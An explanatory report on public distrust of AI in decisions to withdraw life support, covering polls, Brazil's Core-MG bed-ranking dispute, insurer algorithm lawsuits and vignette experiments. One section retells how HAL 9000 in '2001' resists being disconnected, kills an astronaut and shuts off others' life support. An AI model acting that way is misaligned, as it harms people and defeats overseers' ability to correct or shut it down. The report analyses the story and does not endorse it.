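# Public distrust of AI in decisions to withdraw life support, and the safeguards that would address it

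## How life support is withdrawn, and what AI does in that decision today

Life support, also called life-sustaining treatment, keeps a patient alive while organs fail. It includes ventilators, which push air into the lungs; dialysis machines, which filter the blood when the kidneys cannot; and drugs that maintain blood pressure. Withdrawing life support means stopping treatment that is already running, while withholding it means never starting it or declining to increase it. Many people do not want an artificial intelligence (AI) system to decide whether to withdraw a patient's life support, and some fear that it would act on an instruction it had misunderstood. Doctors, patients and families make this decision every day, through a procedure that someone can halt at several points. AI so far has a small part in the procedure.

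A DNR ("do not resuscitate") order is a narrow case of withholding, in which a doctor instructs the team not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart or breathing stops. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, expects such orders to follow the patient's wishes. A DNR order does not by itself limit any other treatment, so a patient can have one while on a ventilator and still be expected to go home. The AMA's *Withholding or withdrawing life sustaining treatment* treats withholding and withdrawing as ethically the same, but acknowledges that stopping a treatment can feel different from never starting it.

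Withdrawal is common, though how common depends heavily on where the patient is. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covered 199 intensive care units in 36 countries over six months in 2015 and 2016. Of 87,951 people admitted, 12,850 died or had their life support limited in some way. Doctors withdrew life support from 36.4% of that group and withheld it from 44.1%. One in five patients whose life support was limited survived their hospital stay, so these percentages are not shares of deaths. Doctors withdrew life support from roughly one in nineteen of all patients admitted.

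Practice differed greatly by region. Treatment was withdrawn from 52.8% of the group in Northern Europe, 13.0% in Africa and 5.8% in Latin America. In Africa, 65.4% of the group died after a failed resuscitation attempt, compared with 3.7% in Northern Europe. The steps below mostly describe practice in North American and European hospitals.

### From prognosis to the removal of the ventilator

The decision to withdraw life support starts with a prognosis. Intensive care doctors (intensivists) estimate whether the patient will survive and in what condition, based on which organs have failed and how much support they need. *Palliative extubation in intensive care units* (Gonçalves, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ventilator removal. In one of them, which followed 851 patients, the main influences on withdrawal were the doctors' own judgement and a low expected chance of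 survival.

Doctors call treatment futile when they think it unlikely to work or not worth pursuing. If they then stop it and the patient dies, the death looks like proof that they were right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it is one reason to want more than one doctor's opinion. A colleague who disagrees can stop the withdrawal. In the unit that *Causes of death and determinants of outcome in critically ill patients* describes, withdrawal went ahead only when at least two senior intensivists agreed on it, together with doctors from other departments and the patient or next of kin.

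The team must also find out whether the patient has capacity, which is the ability to understand a medical choice, make it and communicate it. According to the AMA, a patient with capacity may refuse any treatment, or have it stopped, even if death will follow and whether or not the illness is terminal. A patient's wish to continue treatment carries slightly less weight, because the AMA does not require doctors to provide treatment that in their best judgement cannot be expected to work. Patients with impaired capacity should still take part as far as they can. In Britain, *National review of end-of-life care withdrawal guidelines for non-invasive advanced respiratory support* found that almost all hospital guidelines on removing breathing support given through a mask called for an assessment of capacity and for the family's involvement.

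Patients in intensive care are often sedated or unconscious, so the team looks for wishes they expressed earlier. A living will states which treatments a person would want or refuse under particular conditions, such as terminal illness. A power of attorney for health care names someone to decide on the person's behalf. Both are advance directives, and according to Prince and colleagues most intensive care patients have none. The decision then passes to a surrogate, someone who decides for a patient lacking capacity. Under the AMA's *Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity* (2022), doctors turn first to anyone the patient appointed, and otherwise to a relative or close associate, as local law provides.

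Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, based on any directive, the patient's views about how to live, and the patient's attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. A son who would want every treatment for himself, but knows that his father dreaded being kept alive by machines, has to follow his father's view. If nobody can reconstruct the patient's view, because the patient never expressed one or never had capacity, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard. This weighs the pain a treatment causes and the impairments it may leave against its likely benefit and the quality of life as the patient experiences it. The process normally stops here if the patient asked for continued treatment in a living will or the surrogate refuses withdrawal.

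Most of this happens in a family meeting, where doctors explain the prognosis and relatives describe the patient. If the outlook is unclear, they can agree on a time-limited trial, in which treatment continues for a set period before everyone reassesses. Relatives who are not ready can ask for one. Kesecioglu, Rusinova and colleagues (2024), in *European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines on end of life*, link formal meetings to greater satisfaction with how the decision was reached, though not with care overall. The evidence for the whole procedure is thin given its importance, with 19 of the 27 recommendations in those guidelines resting on expert opinion.

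In some countries the medical team makes the final decision alone, in others the surrogate does, and in others they share it. If they cannot agree, they usually turn to an ethics committee, a hospital group that reviews hard cases. The AMA advises doctors to consult one if a dispute persists, if no surrogate can be found, or if a surrogate's choice clearly violates what the patient valued. Either the doctor or the family can therefore delay a withdrawal that the other wants. What can follow the consultation varies by place. Prince and colleagues contrast Texas, where a doctor who has consulted an ethics committee may withdraw treatment as futile, with Canada, where doctors may not do so unilaterally and authority rests with the surrogate or an independent board.

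Once the decision is final, a doctor writes it as an order. If the doctor will not sign, the bedside staff have no order to carry out. In *Intensive End-of-Life Care*, Knapp, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) studied a standard set of orders introduced in two intensive care units in Saskatchewan, Canada. Nurses scored pain, agitation and breathlessness on three scales, and the scores guided doses of opioids and sedatives. Another protocol set out how to reduce the ventilator's support in steps. Previously, nurses had relied on their own experience to judge the dose.

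The order set was missing for unclear reasons from 25% of charts before the change, 17% during the trial period and 32% afterwards. Someone may still have given an order in these cases, but the gaps make a written form a weaker barrier in practice than in theory.

Comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms, begins before any machine stops and continues until death. Staff sometimes worry that the drugs themselves are killing the patient. Interviewees in Saskatchewan said that having a symptom score to guide treatment eased this worry. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Knapp and colleagues found no difference in total sedative doses or time to death after the new orders were introduced, and a study of 75 patients, included in the review by Gonçalves and colleagues, found that opioids and sedatives did not hasten death after the ventilator was removed.

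Staff generally withdraw the ventilator last, because death usually follows soon after. They either remove the breathing tube at once (immediate extubation) or gradually turn the ventilator down first (terminal weaning). In a French study of 458 patients that Gonçalves and colleagues include, immediate extubation caused patients more respiratory distress than terminal weaning but made no difference to their relatives' psychological wellbeing. *Causes of death and determinants of outcome in critically ill patients* describes a unit where doctors stopped circulatory support or machines such as those used for dialysis, but left the ventilator running.

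Until the breathing tube is removed, a patient or surrogate who authorised the withdrawal can still revoke consent, and staff can pause to treat distress. In Saskatchewan, the median time from removing the tube to death was between 11 and 17 minutes, so an error noticed only after removal may be impossible to correct.

### Four roles for an AI system

An AI system could predict an outcome in this procedure, recommend a choice, draft an order for a doctor to sign, or act alone. These roles differ in how much they leave for a person to do, and people often conflate them in public debate.

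Prediction has the most research behind it. Prince and colleagues cite a model from Taiwan that used the past records of critically ill patients on ventilators to predict who would die within 30 days, 90 days and a year. Such a model could inform the prognosis at the start of the procedure. Preference predictors, which estimate what an incapacitated patient would have chosen, would be used later, alongside the surrogate. But a probability of survival is not enough on its own to justify stopping life support. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says in the Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* that she would view a 5% chance differently for the victim of a sudden assault than for someone who has been ill for years and does not want to go through it again.

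A recommending system goes further and names an option. VentPilot, which a team from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and other centres published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. It learned from the recorded treatment of past patients and from intensivists' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a blog post on the study, reports that patients whose care happened to resemble VentPilot's recommendations spent 5.0 more days free of the ventilator in one group of 283 patients and 3.1 more in another of 1,011. No patient was assigned to VentPilot-guided treatment, so the difference may partly reflect which patients were easier to treat. VentPilot also recommends only how to ventilate a patient, not whether to continue ventilation.

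Drafting an order calls for an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools as well as produce text. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into four levels. Models at the lowest level explain medical facts, those at the second organise records, those at the third give recommendations, and those at the highest act as agents under human supervision. The example task for an agent is "Assemble prior results, draft an order, queue for sign-off." The paper describes a category of system and is not evidence that any hospital uses one for withdrawal orders. If a hospital did, a person could still stop a mistake at sign-off.

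The scale that Ye and colleagues propose has no level for a medical AI that acts without supervision. Some hospital machines act without waiting for a person, and they are easily mistaken for such an AI. Many modern ventilators, for example, measure the patient's breathing and raise or lower their pressure or rate to meet a target, within limits that a clinician has set. This is automatic control, like a thermostat's, and it need not involve AI. The ventilator has no information about the patient's wishes and plays no part in deciding whether ventilation should continue.

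No hospital is known to let an AI system withdraw life support without a human decision. Prince and colleagues reviewed existing and potential tools, and in June 2026 described the use of AI in judgements of futility as "largely nascent and theoretical". They also insist that doctors or courts should keep final responsibility. Their review was not a systematic search, so it could have missed a small or unpublicised trial.

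Automated systems already affect who gets treatment, and current disputes centre on this. In *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, Knowles (2026) reports on a pilot scheme in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Keith Magnuson, aged 83, was waiting for a back procedure when Medicare refused three times to cover part of it. At the third refusal he learned that the decision had come from AI. It is unclear from his account whether a person had also reviewed it, and the decision was about paying for a procedure, not withdrawing life support.

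In Brazil, Rebeca Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, died after waiting five days for an intensive care bed. IBTimes UK's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI Flags Her as Too Low a Priority* covers her family's lawsuit. The state of Minas Gerais scores patients waiting for beds. Molina's sister, who is also the family's lawyer, says that the system kept her score at 6.8 when it should have been 10, and that doctors at the bedside could not overrule it. The state health department says that transfers depend on a bed being free. The dispute is about access to life support, and nobody alleges that the system withdrew it.

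## How widespread the distrust is, and which cases feed it

Recent surveys show that most people want a human to be responsible for important medical decisions, and that Americans have become less open to AI in their own care. No known representative poll covers life support, so estimates of that fear must rely on answers to milder questions. The cases behind the fear are easier to examine. They include a death in Brazil, lawsuits against US insurers, and a film in which a computer turns off people's life support, which did not happen in the other cases.

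### What pollsters have asked

In polls by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), a US university hospital, the share of adults open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The 2026 poll had a national sample of 1,007 and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a ten-point drop is unlikely to be chance if the earlier sample was about as large. Ravi Tripathi, the hospital's chief health informatics officer, compares the drop to the hype cycle that any new technology goes through, and expects openness to rise again over the next two to five years. He may be right, but two polls are not enough to predict which way opinion will move next.

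The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% think it is extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about any use of AI in their care. It also reports that 53% think they have little or no say over whether providers use it. While 63% would like more say, 21% are comfortable with what they have.

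Respondents were more likely to want to be told about AI when more was at stake. If AI scheduled an appointment, 56% thought the provider should tell them, compared with 64% if it ordered a repeat prescription, 72% if it took notes and 81% if it made a diagnosis. Someone could welcome AI and still want to be told about it, so these figures don't measure distrust directly. Only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure, so most respondents were judging something they had never knowingly encountered in a clinic.

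Other US polls show the same pattern. In March 2026, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,500 adults about tasks they might hand to AI. According to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, people were comfortable with AI doing dull or impersonal jobs such as proofreading, but less comfortable with AI diagnosing illness, preparing tax returns or driving their taxi. Age made little difference. Respondents also had little confidence that AI companies would make sure AI was used appropriately.

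Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) comes closest to asking about treatment. In May 2026, the firm asked 1,000 US adults which tasks on a list they would trust only a human provider to do, rather than an AI agent. About a third (31.8%) chose dietary advice, 50.9% chose interpreting their test results or records, and 62.9% chose adjusting their medicines. Some life support consists of drugs that staff adjust from hour to hour, but respondents were more likely thinking of tablets they take at home. The question also leaves open whether the agent would change the dose itself or only suggest a change to a doctor, which is very different.

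If the trend continued, more than 62.9% would want a human to decide about a ventilator. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from decisions about prescriptions to decisions about life support, and answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Better evidence comes from experiments that presented people with the life-support decision directly, though their samples were not representative.

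*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 outpatients who came for scans at a London hospital network between September 2023 and January 2024. Most thought that AI would be useful in healthcare (78%) and that the health service should use it (64%). But 50% would not trust a computer to make medical decisions, and only 23% would. Most also thought that doctors should be responsible for decisions involving AI (71%) and that it was important to be treated as a person and not a number (93%).

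The researchers recruited whichever patients attended and agreed to take part, but excluded inpatients and anyone having an urgent scan, so nobody in the sample was in the position of an intensive care patient. The answers are also about three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

### Using AI while refusing it authority

The Ohio State poll that found openness falling also found that 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. These results seem to conflict, perhaps partly because of what people count as an important decision. 62% used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, and someone who then stayed at home could well have counted that as an important decision. Only 25% had used it to compare treatments or help choose one. Verasight found lower use, with 55.7% reporting no use of AI for their health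 in the previous three months, though its question would miss earlier use.

People also turn to AI when they cannot afford a doctor or have stopped trusting one. Fox 5 New York's *AI shaping our health care decisions* (2026) summarises a Gallup poll in which more than 40% of recent users said that they could not pay for a doctor's visit or did not want to. Another 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past. Their use of a chatbot is weak evidence that they would prefer it to a good doctor. Others used AI to prepare for a doctor's visit, and 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a professional.

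Gallup also found that 14% had skipped a visit because of what AI told them. The article overstates how common this is by describing it as 14% of everyone polled. Gallup's estimate of 14 million people implies a base of about 100 million, presumably adults who use AI for health questions.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, ask again or ring a doctor. A patient on a ventilator can do none of this, and if an AI system made the decision to withdraw life support, it would take effect on someone who had not asked for it. People who use AI every day can therefore object to this use without contradicting themselves.

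The London survey gives this reading some statistical support. Maclean and colleagues found three clusters of answers that tended to go together, covering AI's usefulness and safety, personal contact, and comparisons with doctors. On a scale where 5 favours AI and 1 opposes it, patients averaged 3.4 on usefulness and safety, 2.6 on comparisons with doctors and 1.7 on personal contact. Views on whether doctors should be responsible fell into none of these clusters. A patient's view of AI's usefulness is therefore a poor guide to whether they want a doctor to be responsible for it, and a more accurate system could convince people that AI is useful without changing their minds about responsibility.

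However, the word "responsible" is ambiguous. Maclean and colleagues read the 71% as opposition to AI that decides on its own, but a patient could also have meant that the doctor should take the blame if something goes wrong. A 2024 online survey by the Health Foundation, a British charity, is clearer. According to Maclean and colleagues, the public opposed every autonomous use of AI in the survey but favoured AI assistance with the same tasks under human supervision. Support was strongest for administrative work and weaker for treatment decisions.

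Distrust does not extend to every life-and-death decision. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023), 69.2% of the 172 people surveyed in Britain found it acceptable to use AI to decide who gets a donated liver. Most expected AI to be less biased than humans (82%) and more consistent (89%). But nearly three-quarters thought it less likely than a human to consider the details of a case, and 61.6% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Those who worried about dehumanisation were less accepting, whereas expecting consistency made no measurable difference.

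Allocating livers differs from withdrawing life support in ways that could explain the result. Several patients need the same organ, so people have an obvious reason to value impartiality. Hospitals also already rank these patients by formula. One common score uses three blood tests to estimate how urgently someone needs a liver, and the British system combines 21 facts about the recipient with seven about the donor. Withdrawing life support usually concerns a single patient and what that patient would have found bearable. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues say that programming an AI to decide when intensive care should stop would be harder, because the decision involves judging future quality of life.

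Their survey was a small pilot with online volunteers, and people who accept AI in allocation may not accept it allocating alone. Still, the survey is a good reason not to assume the public opposes medical AI whenever a life is at stake. People seem to mind it less when the task looks like applying a rule fairly.

### HAL 9000

The best-known machine to turn off life support is HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Two astronauts are awake and three are hibernating in units that HAL controls. After HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to work, the two astronauts discuss disconnecting it where they think it cannot hear them, but it reads their lips. HAL kills one of them during a spacewalk and, while the other is outside recovering the body, shuts down life support for the three hibernating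 astronauts.

Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, attributed HAL's breakdown to conflicting instructions, and explained this most fully in the sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's designers had built it to process information without distorting or concealing it. Officials then ordered it to hide the real purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who were awake. HAL could not obey both instructions while the astronauts were around to ask questions, but it could complete the mission without them.

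This fear differs slightly from the fear that an AI will misunderstand an instruction. HAL understood each order, but the people who gave the orders had not noticed that they conflicted. The story also depends on HAL controlling the equipment directly and needing nobody's approval to use it. As far as anyone knows, hospitals do not give an AI system that combination today. HAL's influence on public distrust is plausible but unmeasured, because none of the poll results above links respondents' opinions to a film.

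### Rebeca Molina and Core-MG

Rebeca Molina, a Brazilian psychologist, died in June 2026 after waiting five days for an intensive care bed. Hers is the closest real case to have reached an international audience. Her family blames Core-MG, the Minas Gerais ranking system. According to Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, Molina went into a hospital in the town of São João Nepomuceno on 2 June with what doctors thought were gallstones. She got rapidly worse, and her family went to court to speed up a transfer. The intensive care unit that took her was about 300 kilometres away, and she died within hours of arriving.

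Molina did get a bed, but her family believes it came too late. Doctors have given the cause of death as septic shock and, according to the family, are still investigating whether something else, such as botulism, contributed. Without that answer, it is hard to say whether an earlier transfer would have saved her.

Her twin sister, Sâmela Furtado, told the Brazilian news programme MG1 that the hospital kept entering new test results but the system did not raise Molina's score. According to IBTimes UK's account of the interview, she said patients with only slightly higher scores moved ahead in the queue. The state health department replied that it had registered Molina immediately, that a bed must be free and suit the patient's clinical needs, and that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed how patients are transferred.

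The state's general description of the system gives doctors a larger role than Furtado's does. According to *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, published by the state news agency, Agência Minas, on 19 June, hospitals fill in required fields about each patient and the software produces a first classification. Regulating doctors, who match patients with beds, then reassess every request. Both accounts could be true. Furtado complained that the doctor at the bedside no longer decides how ill a patient is, and the regulating doctor is someone else, who reviews the case from a regulation centre and sees what the form contains. Much would depend on how often regulating doctors change the software's classification, and the state's description does not include that figure.

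It is also unclear how much Core-MG relies on AI. Gizmodo and IBTimes UK both say it uses AI, while Agência Minas mentions only "modern technologies" and care protocols. A fixed formula could produce a priority score from a form, as one does for the liver scores.

Brazilian officials and doctors were already fighting over the system before Molina fell ill. According to *Prefeitura cobra Estado após mudança em sistema de regulação provocar superlotação* (2026), state prosecutors sued over its abrupt introduction, warning of an "operational collapse" in bed allocation. On 22 May, three days after the launch, a judge ordered the state to restore the old system, SUSfácil. The president of the state's highest court later suspended that order, ruling that there was no concrete proof of a general collapse and that switching back risked more disruption. The health department said that it had tested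 the system before launch and that more than 200 doctors were assessing cases and deciding where patients should go.

The city of Juiz de Fora brought another suit on 9 June. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026), the city says that the state did not transfer data properly and that more than 700 patients from elsewhere reached the city's hospitals outside the usual channels.

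At a hearing in the state legislature on 1 July, the complaints were again mostly about a rushed launch. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor, said he and his colleagues had no part in designing the system and received too little training in it. He also said it had sent patients to hospitals not equipped to treat them. Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, promised to look into the prosecutors' reports. She acknowledged that staff without a university-level qualification had at times worked on regulation, but said this was not the current model. Her admission slightly weakens the assurance that a doctor reviews each case.

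The state also claims a large benefit. Agência Minas reports 36% fewer deaths in the first month than in the same period a year earlier, along with shorter waits. But daily requests had risen from about 2,500 to 4,500, so the two groups of patients may not be comparable, and the figure does not account for other changes during the year. Prosecutors told the hearing that they could not get the number of patients who had died while waiting for a bed, which would be the most useful figure.

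If Core-MG did contribute to Molina's death, it did so by delaying intensive care, and any badly introduced software could have the same likely faults. The family's complaint is still just as serious, because a score that bedside doctors cannot correct is dangerous whether or not AI produced it.

### Insurers' algorithms

US lawsuits against health insurers reflect a suspicion that companies will use software to save money at patients' expense. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care after 19 days of physical therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 over the following year, until he died.

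The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program that estimates how long such care should last by comparing a patient with past patients. They allege that the company expected staff to keep close to the estimate even when the patient's own doctors disagreed. They also say that patients who appealed against these refusals won more than 90% of the time. By the plaintiffs' own estimate, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% figure is not an error rate, though it is widely repeated as one.

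UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps to plan care and does not decide what the company will pay for. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim rests on policy documents for members stating that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge was deciding whether the case could proceed and made no finding on how UnitedHealth had used the program.

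A July 2023 lawsuit in California against another insurer, Cigna, concerns a process that did include doctors. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Cigna's doctors turned down more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had first flagged claims in which the test did not match an approved diagnosis. Cigna says the program only matches codes and involves no AI. If that timing is right, the doctors' sign-off added very little, and patients who had heard about it would have reason to doubt the value of a promised human review.

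Several US states have since restricted how insurers may use AI. Neither suit involves life support, but both give people a reason to wonder who chose a medical algorithm and how much money the choice saves whoever made it.

### Objections to an AI surrogate

Two US neurosurgeons, Anthony DiGiorgio of the University of California, San Francisco, and a colleague, raise the same worry about money in an opinion piece for Fox News. They were responding to a proposal in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for a chatbot that would report what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. It would learn the patient's values from sources such as social media posts, church attendance, donations, travel records and past medical choices. The surgeons think this "goes too far".

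Several of their objections are about what could go wrong. The chatbot might rely on a post from years ago. Criminals who break into hospital networks might tamper with it. An insurer or hospital that paid for it might have it tuned to nudge families towards a profitable choice. They point out that this could work in either direction, because withdrawing life support might save Medicare money, while continuing it might bring in revenue for a hospital.

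Human surrogates have some of the same weaknesses. A daughter may be relying on a conversation from ten years ago, and a relative may stand to inherit. But doctors can question surrogates in a family meeting, and a surrogate's mistake affects one patient, while a bias in a widely used program could affect thousands before anyone noticed. Better data, security and independent funding would reduce these risks, so this part of the surgeons' case supports safeguards as much as it supports a ban.

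The surgeons' other objection would remain even if the data were perfectly accurate. They argue that people are more than a record of their past selves, and that a surrogate is trusted to judge situations the patient never foresaw as well as to report the patient's earlier views. This is partly right. Substituted judgment leaves a surrogate less freedom than the surgeons imply, but the surrogate still has to judge how a remark about "being kept alive by machines" applies to two weeks on a ventilator. Evidence that the chatbot predicts patients' choices well will not reassure someone who holds this view. The piece describes the experience of two doctors and gives no data on how many patients or colleagues agree with them.

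### What the record of deaths contains

For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for incidents in which an AI system had contributed to a death or could have. He found no case of an AI system withdrawing a patient's life support. The largest group, with more than 50 incidents, involved robots. Well over 30 of these were crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars, and about 15 involved military uses. Some of the robots had no AI, including industrial machines running ordinary programs and surgical robots that surgeons controlled remotely.

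Other deaths involved information or persuasion. Drivers died after following directions from navigation apps, and families blamed social media recommendations for suicides and fatal accidents. In two cases, people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had driven someone to suicide.

The incidents closest to life support are in a group Tuovinen calls essential services. They include a system for ranking patients who need a liver transplant, a program that set staffing levels in care homes, and an identity check that cut people off from welfare. In these cases, as in the Core-MG dispute, the alleged harm came from people not getting help. Tuovinen cautions that the role of AI is not always clear.

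He describes the search as tentative. He sorted the incidents alone, did not aim to find every case, and consulted the databases in April 2025, more than a year before Core-MG went into use. The databases would also contain no life-support case if hospitals do not let AI make the decision, so the absence of one is not evidence of how safely AI would make it. Databases built largely from news stories and public submissions would also be unlikely to include a death in intensive care that nobody had connected with software.

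## Experiments comparing AI and human doctors who turn off life support

Psychologists study how people would judge an AI system that withdrew life support by writing several versions of a short fictional story, or vignette, and comparing how people rate them. The versions differ in one detail, such as whether the doctor is a human or a robot. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues report eight such experiments with 5,837 people, by their count. In most of them, people approved less of turning off a comatose man's life support when an AI had made or recommended the decision. The gap was typically half a point to one point on a seven-point scale.

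Laakasuo and colleagues were looking for the asymmetry effect, in which people judge the same decision differently when a machine makes it than when a human does. In an early example, Malle and colleagues (2015) asked people about sacrificing one life to save five. People blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot about equally for either. In a 2023 experiment by Laakasuo's group, a patient refused medication. People approved of a human nurse equally whether or not the nurse forced the patient to take it, but tolerated a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal.

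The asymmetry effect can lower approval of one choice without changing approval of the alternative, whereas a general dislike of machines making decisions should lower approval of whatever the machine chooses. Most of the disagreement about how to explain the results concerns this difference.

### A man in a coma in 2051

The story takes place in 2051, when machine learning has made medical prognosis accurate. A man called Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A doctor, either human or robot, reviews his data, concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, and then either turns off his ventilator or keeps it on. In the first experiment, 628 English speakers from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, each read one of the four versions.

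They then rated six statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). One statement was that the physician "did what was right". Another, scored in reverse, was "It is morally wrong to carry out such a decision". The six ratings together gave a score for moral approval.

Participants rated turning off the ventilator 0.76 points lower when the robot did it than when the human did (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.04). Their approval of keeping it on did not measurably differ between the two. Overall, participants preferred turning it off by 0.48 points, which the researchers had not expected, so the robot lost approval for making the choice that people generally thought was better.

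A Czech version with 301 people showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points for turning life support off and no gap for keeping it on. The participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited at science fiction conventions and in online fan groups. Such people might be friendlier to robots than most, so the gap could be larger among the wider Czech public, but the experiment did not test this.

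A gap of half a point or more is noticeable, but people disagreed far more about turning off Andy's ventilator than about the robot's involvement. In both samples, the combination of who decided and what they decided accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

### When the AI only gives advice

A hospital would be more likely to let an AI system recommend withdrawing life support than carry it out, so Laakasuo and colleagues split the work between two characters. One recommends turning off the ventilator, and the other re-evaluates the recommendation and decides. In one version a senior physician advises a junior physician, in another an AI advises the junior physician, and in another an AI advises a robot doctor. In each version, the character who decides turns the ventilator off.

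Approval was highest for the two humans and lowest for the AI and the robot. The estimated trend between these teams was 0.81 points among 285 Finnish speakers and 1.04 among 401 English speakers. The all-human team scored 0.57 and 0.77 points higher, respectively, than the two teams that included AI, taken together. The trends in the paper's captions are in the same direction but smaller, at 0.59 and 0.75, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

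A larger experiment with 1,154 people added a condition in which a human advised a robot, and every participant rated both turning off the ventilator and leaving it on. Approval of turning it off again fell as AI took more of the roles, and was 0.63 points lower when both the adviser and the decision-maker were AI than when both were human. An AI recommendation specifically lowered approval of turning off the ventilator, so giving a human the final decision did not remove the objection.

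However, the AI adviser always replaced a senior physician, and the human who decided was always a junior one. Some participants may have objected more to losing the experienced doctor than to the AI. In the researchers' pooled analysis of their own experiments, which provides a rough check, approval was 0.13 standard deviations lower with an AI adviser than with a human one, and 0.08 lower than with no adviser at all. If that comparison is sound, AI advice itself lowers approval, but only very slightly.

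People may welcome advice from AI when a doctor still makes the decision. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide whether to operate on a child hit by a car. The operation could prevent permanent paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Sixty-four people wanted a doctor to decide with advice from a computer called HealthComp, 32 wanted the doctor to decide without it, and four wanted HealthComp to decide. Bigman and Gray urge caution about this result, and choosing who should decide about surgery is a different task from judging a withdrawal of life support that has already happened. In interviews about kidney allocation reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), most participants likewise thought that AI could be useful but that a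 human should make the final decision.

The larger experiment also makes it less certain that people are indifferent to whether an AI or a human keeps life support on. Across the two endings combined, approval was lower when the decision-maker was a robot. This gap was larger when the ventilator was turned off, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The published statistics also suggest that the analysis treated each person's two ratings as coming from two different people, and a result this close to the cut-off could easily change under a different analysis.

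### A conscious patient who asks to die

In another experiment, 830 people read about an elderly patient who, unlike Andy, can say what he wants. He is terminally ill, feels that he is suffocating, and repeatedly tells his doctor that he does not want to suffer any more. The doctor is either a human called Roger or a robot called Roger-X. Depending on the version, the doctor never starts the respirator, removes it after starting it, gives pain relief that also causes the patient's death, or gives drugs intended to cause death.

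Laakasuo and colleagues write in their abstract that the gap between human and AI doctors disappeared for active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection or the removal of a respirator at the patient's demand. The University of Turku's press release about the paper, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), also uses lethal injection as its example.

The results contradict this. Across the four treatments, people approved of the human's decision 0.43 points more than the robot's. The gap was statistically significant for withholding the respirator, for the dangerous pain relief and for the drugs intended to kill. It was not significant for removing the respirator, at 0.29 points (confidence interval -0.11 to 0.70).

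In their discussion section, Laakasuo and colleagues give another account, in which the asymmetry effect appeared only for the drugs intended to kill. This makes more sense under their definition, since a penalty that applies to everything a robot does is not an asymmetry. Approval of the robot was significantly lower for these drugs than for the other treatments, while the drop for the human was smaller and could have been due to chance. This account would still not justify the claim in the abstract that the lower approval of AI went away.

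It is also unclear whether removing the respirator is a real exception. The researchers' main test found no significant evidence that the gap between human and robot depended on the treatment. The experiment did not detect a gap for removing the respirator, but only about 100 people read each version, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include no gap, the average gap in this experiment, and the 0.52 points found in the Czech sample.

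The figures for the individual treatments also come from a revised scale. After seeing the data, the researchers dropped one of the six statements, that the physician did what was best for the patient, because answers to it did not follow the same pattern as answers to the others. They could not explain why. The overall preference for the human appeared on both scales, but the change had more effect on the comparison between treatments.

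The mistake matters because a patient with capacity may have a ventilator stopped on request, under the AMA guidance described earlier, whereas lethal injection remains illegal in many countries. Anyone who relied on the abstract might conclude that people would accept a lethal injection from an AI as readily as from a doctor, when participants approved of it less from an AI.

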